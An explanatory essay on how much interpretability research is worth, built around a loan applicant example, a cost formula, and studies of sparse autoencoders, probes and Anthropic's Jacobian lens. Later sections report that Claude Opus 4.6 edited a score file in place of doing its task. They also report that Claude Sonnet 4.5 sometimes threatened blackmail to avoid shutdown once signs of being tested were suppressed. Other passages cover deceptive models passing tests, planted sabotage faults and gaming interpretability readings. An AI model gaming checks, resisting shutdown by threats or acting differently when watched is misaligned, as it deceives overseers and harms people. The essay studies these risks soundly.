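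The Bank of England found that outside suppliers provided a third of AI use cases in British finance in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The top three model suppliers made up 44 per cent of those that firms named, up from 18 per cent two years earlier. If every supplier named accounted for the same number of use cases, those three would supply about 15 per cent of the AI use cases in the survey. This estimate is rough because one supplier may sell many different models and a firm may use one of them for millions of decisions. The top three data suppliers made up 33 per cent of those named, and sharing data can produce shared errors even when the models differ.

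### Finding and correcting a shared fault

All of this can happen with a readable model too. If ten banks adopted the same points score as Dana's bank, they would all refuse her. Bommasani and colleagues found shared failures in logistic regression too. Making a shared model readable would therefore not stop it from excluding the same people everywhere, but it would let Dana see that paying off €2,000 of debt would get her a loan at any of the ten banks. With a shared neural network, she might get ten refusals without learning what to change.

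Opacity also makes a shared fault harder to find. If nine banks with different models accept an applicant and the tenth refuses her, the tenth has a reason to check its model. If all ten use the same model and refuse her, the refusals look like independent judgments. Someone reading a points-based score might notice an absurd weight, much as doctors noticed the asthma effect in the pneumonia model, but they would not spot such a fault by reading a large network's parameters.

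Banks may not discover the fault through experience either. If no bank lends to people like Dana, none learns whether they would have repaid. Hedden and Raghavan think this failure to explore is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In one of their simulations, people choose one after another between two options of unknown quality, always picking the one with the better results so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people who share all their information may abandon it for good. If they are split into groups that don't share results, someone is more likely to keep trying it and discover its value. Large online platforms reduce this problem by sometimes trying options that look worse, and banks could do the same by lending to a few applicants just below the pass mark.

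When somebody finds a fault in a shared model, its supplier can correct it once for everybody. Ten banks with separate models would need ten investigations and ten repairs. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when every outcome comes from a single ranking than when it results from many algorithms interacting.

But customers have to install the correction. Many organisations kept using Epic's first sepsis model long after the company released a better one. A correction also doesn't reopen past decisions. Unless someone tells Dana that the model was wrong about her, she has no reason to apply again.

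## How much the spread of neural networks adds to the value of interpretability research

A discovery about the inside of a neural network prevents harm only if it exposes a fault that people would otherwise have missed and somebody then acts on it. The step from "more neural networks" to "more valuable research" leaves this out. A rough formula puts it back:

value per year = D × h × g × p

Here D is the number of decisions that opaque systems make or shape in a year, and h is the average harm per decision from unnoticed faults. g is the fraction of that harm that people could prevent only by inspecting the inside of the network, and p is the chance that research produces a working method for doing so.

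Suppose opaque systems shape 100 million decisions a year, and hidden faults in them cost people an average of $2 per decision. Suppose also that a tenth of this harm comes from faults that no outside test would find, and that interpretability research has a one in five chance of producing a method that catches them. With these invented numbers, the research is worth 100 million × $2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = $4 million a year.

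If the number of decisions doubles and nothing else changes, the value doubles to $8 million, as the argument from spread to risk implies. But if people invent better outside tests that miss only 1 per cent of the harm, g falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the value for the original number of decisions falls to $400,000. The number of decisions would have to grow tenfold to make up for the loss.

The average of $2 can also mislead. It might come from 99 million minor decisions that cost 10 cents each and one million serious ones that cost $190 each. Doubling the minor decisions would then nearly double D but add only about 5 per cent to the total harm. A boom in chatbots that summarise meetings could therefore greatly increase the neural share of AI but add little to the value of the research. On the other hand, a one-in-a-million chance of a $2 million disaster also averages $2, and much of the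 concern about advanced AI involves rare disasters.

Someone deciding whether to fund more research needs to know how much the extra money would raise p. If another $10 million raised p from 0.20 to 0.22, the gain would be $400,000 a year, so recovering the cost would take 25 years. The cost of the research depends more on the number of different networks than on the number of decisions, because if ten banks rent the same LLM, one study covers them all.

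### Amodei's forecast

Amodei thinks tests of behavior will miss a lot, because a deceptive system would behave well while being tested. He compares relying on such tests to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Developers also can't know that a prompt can trick a model into giving dangerous help until somebody finds one that does. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such prompts.

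Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would check a model for a wide range of problems. Developers would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

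Amodei also expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the full scan might come too late. He therefore describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and wants export controls on chips partly because a lead of a year or two over China could give researchers more time. But he doesn't want governments to mandate such scans yet, since it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do.

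Amodei's evidence includes cases in which researchers traced a model's steps. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model activated features for Dallas, then Texas, then Austin. Working by hand, researchers had found only a small number of these chains by 2025, and he expected a model to contain millions. Since Anthropic hopes to profit from this research, his forecast needs support from independent tests.

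### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Much of the progress Amodei describes came from sparse autoencoders. Because of superposition, each neuron in an LLM helps represent many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate them. It converts the LLM's internal numbers into a combination of patterns from a very long list, and it is trained to use few patterns while still rebuilding the original numbers accurately from those patterns alone. For example, it might represent 4,000 numbers with 50 patterns out of 100,000.

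Researchers, or another LLM, then look at the texts that activate each pattern and name it. One pattern in Anthropic's research represented genres of music that express discontent. When the company strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these patterns helped detect users with harmful intentions from the internal activity of a chat model with 9 billion parameters. They reasoned that a method that would one day expose deception should already be useful for a simpler task.

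The comparison method was a linear probe, which works much like Dana's points score, except that its inputs are the network's internal numbers and its weights come from examples labelled harmful or harmless. The methods were trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 new ones from other sources, which included unfamiliar tricks for disguising a harmful request. Some harmless requests also looked harmful, such as an instruction to put a dangerous text into capital letters.

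The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new examples. A single pattern from a sparse autoencoder couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 patterns together fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders helped Smith and colleagues notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team still decided to give research on autoencoders lower priority, but kept them as a tool.

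Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results disappeared each time they looked hard for a good alternative. Two researchers worked on both studies, so the second does not confirm the first fully independently.

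Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind experiment was a poor test of autoencoders, because even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a better classifier than a probe. He thought such results should instead lower people's estimate of how much interpretability as a whole is needed. He doesn't count a probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify.

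But a linear probe still needs access to the network's internal numbers. The DeepMind result lowers p in the formula for one elaborate method and raises it for one that needs little compute. It shows little about g, because the harmful intention was in the user's text, and a program that read only that text might also have found it.

The disappointment spread beyond autoencoders. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of attempts to work out the mechanisms inside networks had failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. Neel Nanda, head of the DeepMind team, no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. The field had meanwhile grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

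Nanda's team kept working on interpretability but changed its approach. In late 2025 it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and to design new ones only when those fail. Nanda explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognised when it was being tested, where the simple method of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than complex ones.

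### Words that a model doesn't write

More recent work gives some reason to raise p again. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool that produces a list of words from a model's internal activity. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, or rates of change, for many outputs. The lens estimates how small changes in the network's internal numbers would affect the chance of each word appearing later, averaged over many texts. This gives one pattern of activity for each word, and researchers can run the model on new text to see which words' patterns are most active.

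When researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This is much better evidence than a plausible saliency map, because changing what the tool had found changed the answers in the expected way.

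The patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed the most active ones, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could hardly do multi-step reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that the lens is imperfect and can identify only concepts that match single items in the model's vocabulary.

Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda, one of the reviewers, replicated the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He expects the lens to suggest explanations that an investigator hadn't thought of, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed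 to help in a given investigation, though he says almost no existing interpretability technique can be relied on to help every time.

False alarms are a serious problem for routine monitoring. Suppose a developer uses a tool to check a million conversations for deception, which occurs in 100 of them. If the tool flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. False alarms matter less when investigators are looking into one suspicious incident, because they can check each result in another way.

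### Faults that outside tests miss

An interpretability method can work well and still add little if a simpler test would have found the same fault. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Explanation methods suggested that the networks had relied partly on features unrelated to the disease, such as markers at the edges of the images.

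A hospital could have discovered the loss of accuracy by testing the network on its own patients, and that would have been enough reason not to use it. Looking at what the network responded to helped explain the failure, which is useful for repairing it. In this case, most of the protection for patients came from the test.

Amodei describes an experiment in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. But Marks, who worked on this research, later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to those tools. A developer that keeps its training data might therefore find some of these faults without looking inside the model.

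Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary with how researchers trained the fault into the model, and that it is unclear whether the tools help as much with faults that arise naturally. Anthropic's lens detected "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" in a model trained to sabotage code, even when its output looked unremarkable. Nanda doubts that this is strong evidence of practical use, and notes that, in general, training a fault into a model can distort its internal activity.

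An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release provides a case in which no one had planted the fault. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model was writing the false values. But anyone who compared the file with the system's real performance would have found the discrepancy, so this case adds little to g.

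A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more persuasive. The model, working as an email assistant, found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never threatened blackmail, but before it had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When researchers suppressed patterns associated with being in a test, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Someone who looked only at its behaviour in the original test would have been too reassured.

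Nanda thinks this effect is probably real but hard to measure, because suppressing a word's pattern also changes what the model is likely to write. Even so, the experiment shows how g could rise as models improve. A model's good behaviour in tests proves less as the model gets better at recognising them. If its written reasoning also becomes less informative, developers will have even fewer ways to check it from outside.

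Marks expects only about 35 per cent of the value of interpretability to come from finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people suspect a problem but have no data that would isolate it. His example is a program that identified people's occupations from short biographies and had learned to rely on their gender. Once researchers knew this, they could remove the program's gender-related features without needing biographies labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words from the text later worked well too. Marks concedes that the task was easier than he had thought, but still expects there to be harder versions where deleting words would not be enough.

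One participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. For now, there are few clear examples of a serious, naturally occurring fault that people found by inspecting a network and could not have found more easily without looking inside it.

### Findings that change a decision

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) respond to this shortage by proposing a different standard of success, which is whether a finding leads someone to take an action outside interpretability research that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. This standard includes g, because a finding that only confirms what an ordinary test has already shown wouldn't lead anyone to act differently.

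They also ask how precisely researchers describe the action and whether anyone has tested it. A claim like "This could help safety research" scores low on both. Ideally, a researcher would specify a change to a model, make it, check that nothing else got worse, and compare the result with those of ordinary methods such as rewriting the prompt or retraining. Comparing it only with other interpretability methods would count for little.

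Interpretability research often falls short of being actionable. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8 per cent were found insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. But Orgad and colleagues also list successes. In one study, researchers identified the training examples that were making a robot's performance worse, and got state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the original data. In another, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

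The formula counts only prevented harm, but a full estimate of the research's value should also include better robots and new chess ideas. Some people who care mainly about safety would object, because methods that help developers understand a model can also help them make it more powerful.

David Bau, another interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work, arguing that nobody can predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that some research should have no immediate use. This seems right for a young field, but it makes p hard to estimate. It also means a funder can't justify a particular curiosity-driven project by pointing to the growing number of neural networks.

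### Dana and the developer

Orgad and colleagues name several groups that might use the findings: developers, engineers who deploy models, experts such as doctors, end users, policymakers and auditors. Dana doesn't belong to any of these groups, because in lending the end user is the loan officer who reads the model's recommendation. The paper treats people like Dana as the concern of a neighbouring field, which studies what someone would have to change to get a different decision.

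Developers have the most to gain because they have the model's parameters, the necessary skills and the power to retrain it. Most interpretability methods need access to a model's internal activity, which a bank that rents an LLM usually doesn't have. If the developer found a fault that affected Dana, it would still have to repair the model or tell the bank for her to benefit.

Evidence from large euro-area banks suggests that many loan decisions may not involve a neural network. If Dana's bank uses boosted trees, research on the internal workings of LLMs won't help it explain why it refused her a loan. If it uses the network with 121 parameters, it can learn most of what she needs to know by changing the four facts about her and running the network again.

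The research would matter more to her if the bank gave her whole application to an LLM. The bank could test the effect of her first name by replacing it, but if the model inferred her age from her writing style, there would be no single fact to replace. To test for that, someone would have to rewrite many applications to sound older or younger while keeping everything else the same. Marks has in mind cases like this, where the data needed to isolate the problem are hard to produce.

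A technique called activation patching might help show what information a model relies on. Researchers copy part of a network's internal activity from one run to another and check whether the output changes. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study suggesting that this can reveal when a model relies on patients' demographic details in clinical predictions. A regulator could use the same technique to look for a representation of age in a lending model, if it had access to the model and someone to do the work.

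### Reviewing the reasoning of a government agency's model

Access would be easier to get if the law required it. Caputo suggests that courts might one day use interpretability to review government agencies' decisions made with AI. Officials may not know their own reasons for a decision, but researchers can at least examine and alter the activity inside a neural network.

He imagines that such an examination could reveal signs of deception, or show that a model had really considered an alternative proposed during a public consultation. Judges would check that the agency had carried out a suitable analysis and that experts had reviewed it, much as they now do with scientific evidence, so they wouldn't have to interpret the network themselves. If the method became reliable, agencies might need less of the paperwork that now stands in for knowledge of their reasoning.

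Caputo says current insight into large models is limited and accepts that researchers may never fully understand their reasoning. Anthropic's experiments illustrate how easily a court could misread the evidence. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in a model reading a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French but still continued it in Spanish when asked to.

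If a tool found the pattern for "older applicant" active while a model was assessing Dana, this wouldn't prove that her age had affected the outcome. Her age could also have affected it without the tool finding the pattern, because the tool can't read most of the model's activity. A court would need to see whether the decision changed when experts altered the pattern.

Developers can also change what these tools find. Anthropic trained a model on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its decisions. Afterwards, the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" during the tasks, and the model behaved dishonestly less often in tests. This is good if the change carries over to real use. But an agency under legal pressure might train its model to produce reassuring readings, so a court should never accept the readings without separate tests of how the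 model behaves.

Much of Caputo's plan doesn't depend on interpretability. He suggests that AI auditors could check every decision, while human reviewers can check only a sample. The auditors could compare similar cases for inconsistent treatment and pass suspicious ones to a person. He admits his proposal would fail if the cost of auditing rose as fast as the complexity of the models.

### Other ways to prevent the same harm

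Interpretability research competes for money and attention with other ways of preventing harm from opaque systems. In the invented example, hidden faults cause $200 million of harm a year, and outside tests could catch the faults behind 90 per cent of it. The table is based on the assumptions that audits of outcomes find half of what they could, and that readable models replace a quarter of the opaque ones, with the same average harm per decision.

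| Option | Harm prevented per year | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of outcomes | $90 million | They miss faults that don't show up in the available data |
| Readable models for a quarter of decisions | Up to $50 million | They do poorly on images and free text |
| Not deploying any of the systems | $200 million | Everyone loses the benefits |
| Interpretability research | $4 million on average | It may not produce a reliable method |

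On these numbers, audits are the obvious place to start. The researchers who found racial bias in the program that chose patients for extra care did so without looking inside it. But auditors have to repeat their work as models change, while a good interpretability method could be useful for years. Audits also work less well for rare disasters, because auditors would have to wait for enough of them to happen before they could measure a rate.

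The case for research is therefore stronger for advanced AI systems that might deceive their developers than for most loan decisions. If outside tests would miss 80 per cent of the harm from such a system, g would be eight times as high as in the example. One of the DeepMind researchers, replying to Marks, gave a similar reason for continuing: outside methods can now answer many questions about why a model does something, but that may change.

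Where a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one, as in several of the comparisons on tabular data, the simplest answer is to use the readable model. This removes the decisions it makes from D, so research on opaque models becomes less valuable as more organisations do this.

Not deploying a system makes sense when its expected harm is greater than its benefit. If each of the 100 million decisions brings $3 of benefit, stopping them all would prevent $200 million of harm but give up $300 million of benefit. But the one million serious decisions cause an average of $190 of harm each. If they bring $50 of benefit each, stopping just those would prevent $190 million of harm and give up only $50 million of benefit.

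Orgad and colleagues think interpretability should make such blunt measures less necessary by reducing the cost of monitoring and repairing models. A regulator can therefore judge a new method by whether it allows safe use of a system that would otherwise have to stay switched off. At present, nobody can use interpretability to reliably verify that a large model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when its parameters are public.

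Caputo argues that if a company keeps its system so secret that nobody can evaluate it, government agencies shouldn't use it for decisions that affect people's rights. This rule doesn't have to wait for interpretability research. A company could often satisfy it by disclosing the system confidentially to a court and to the other side's experts.
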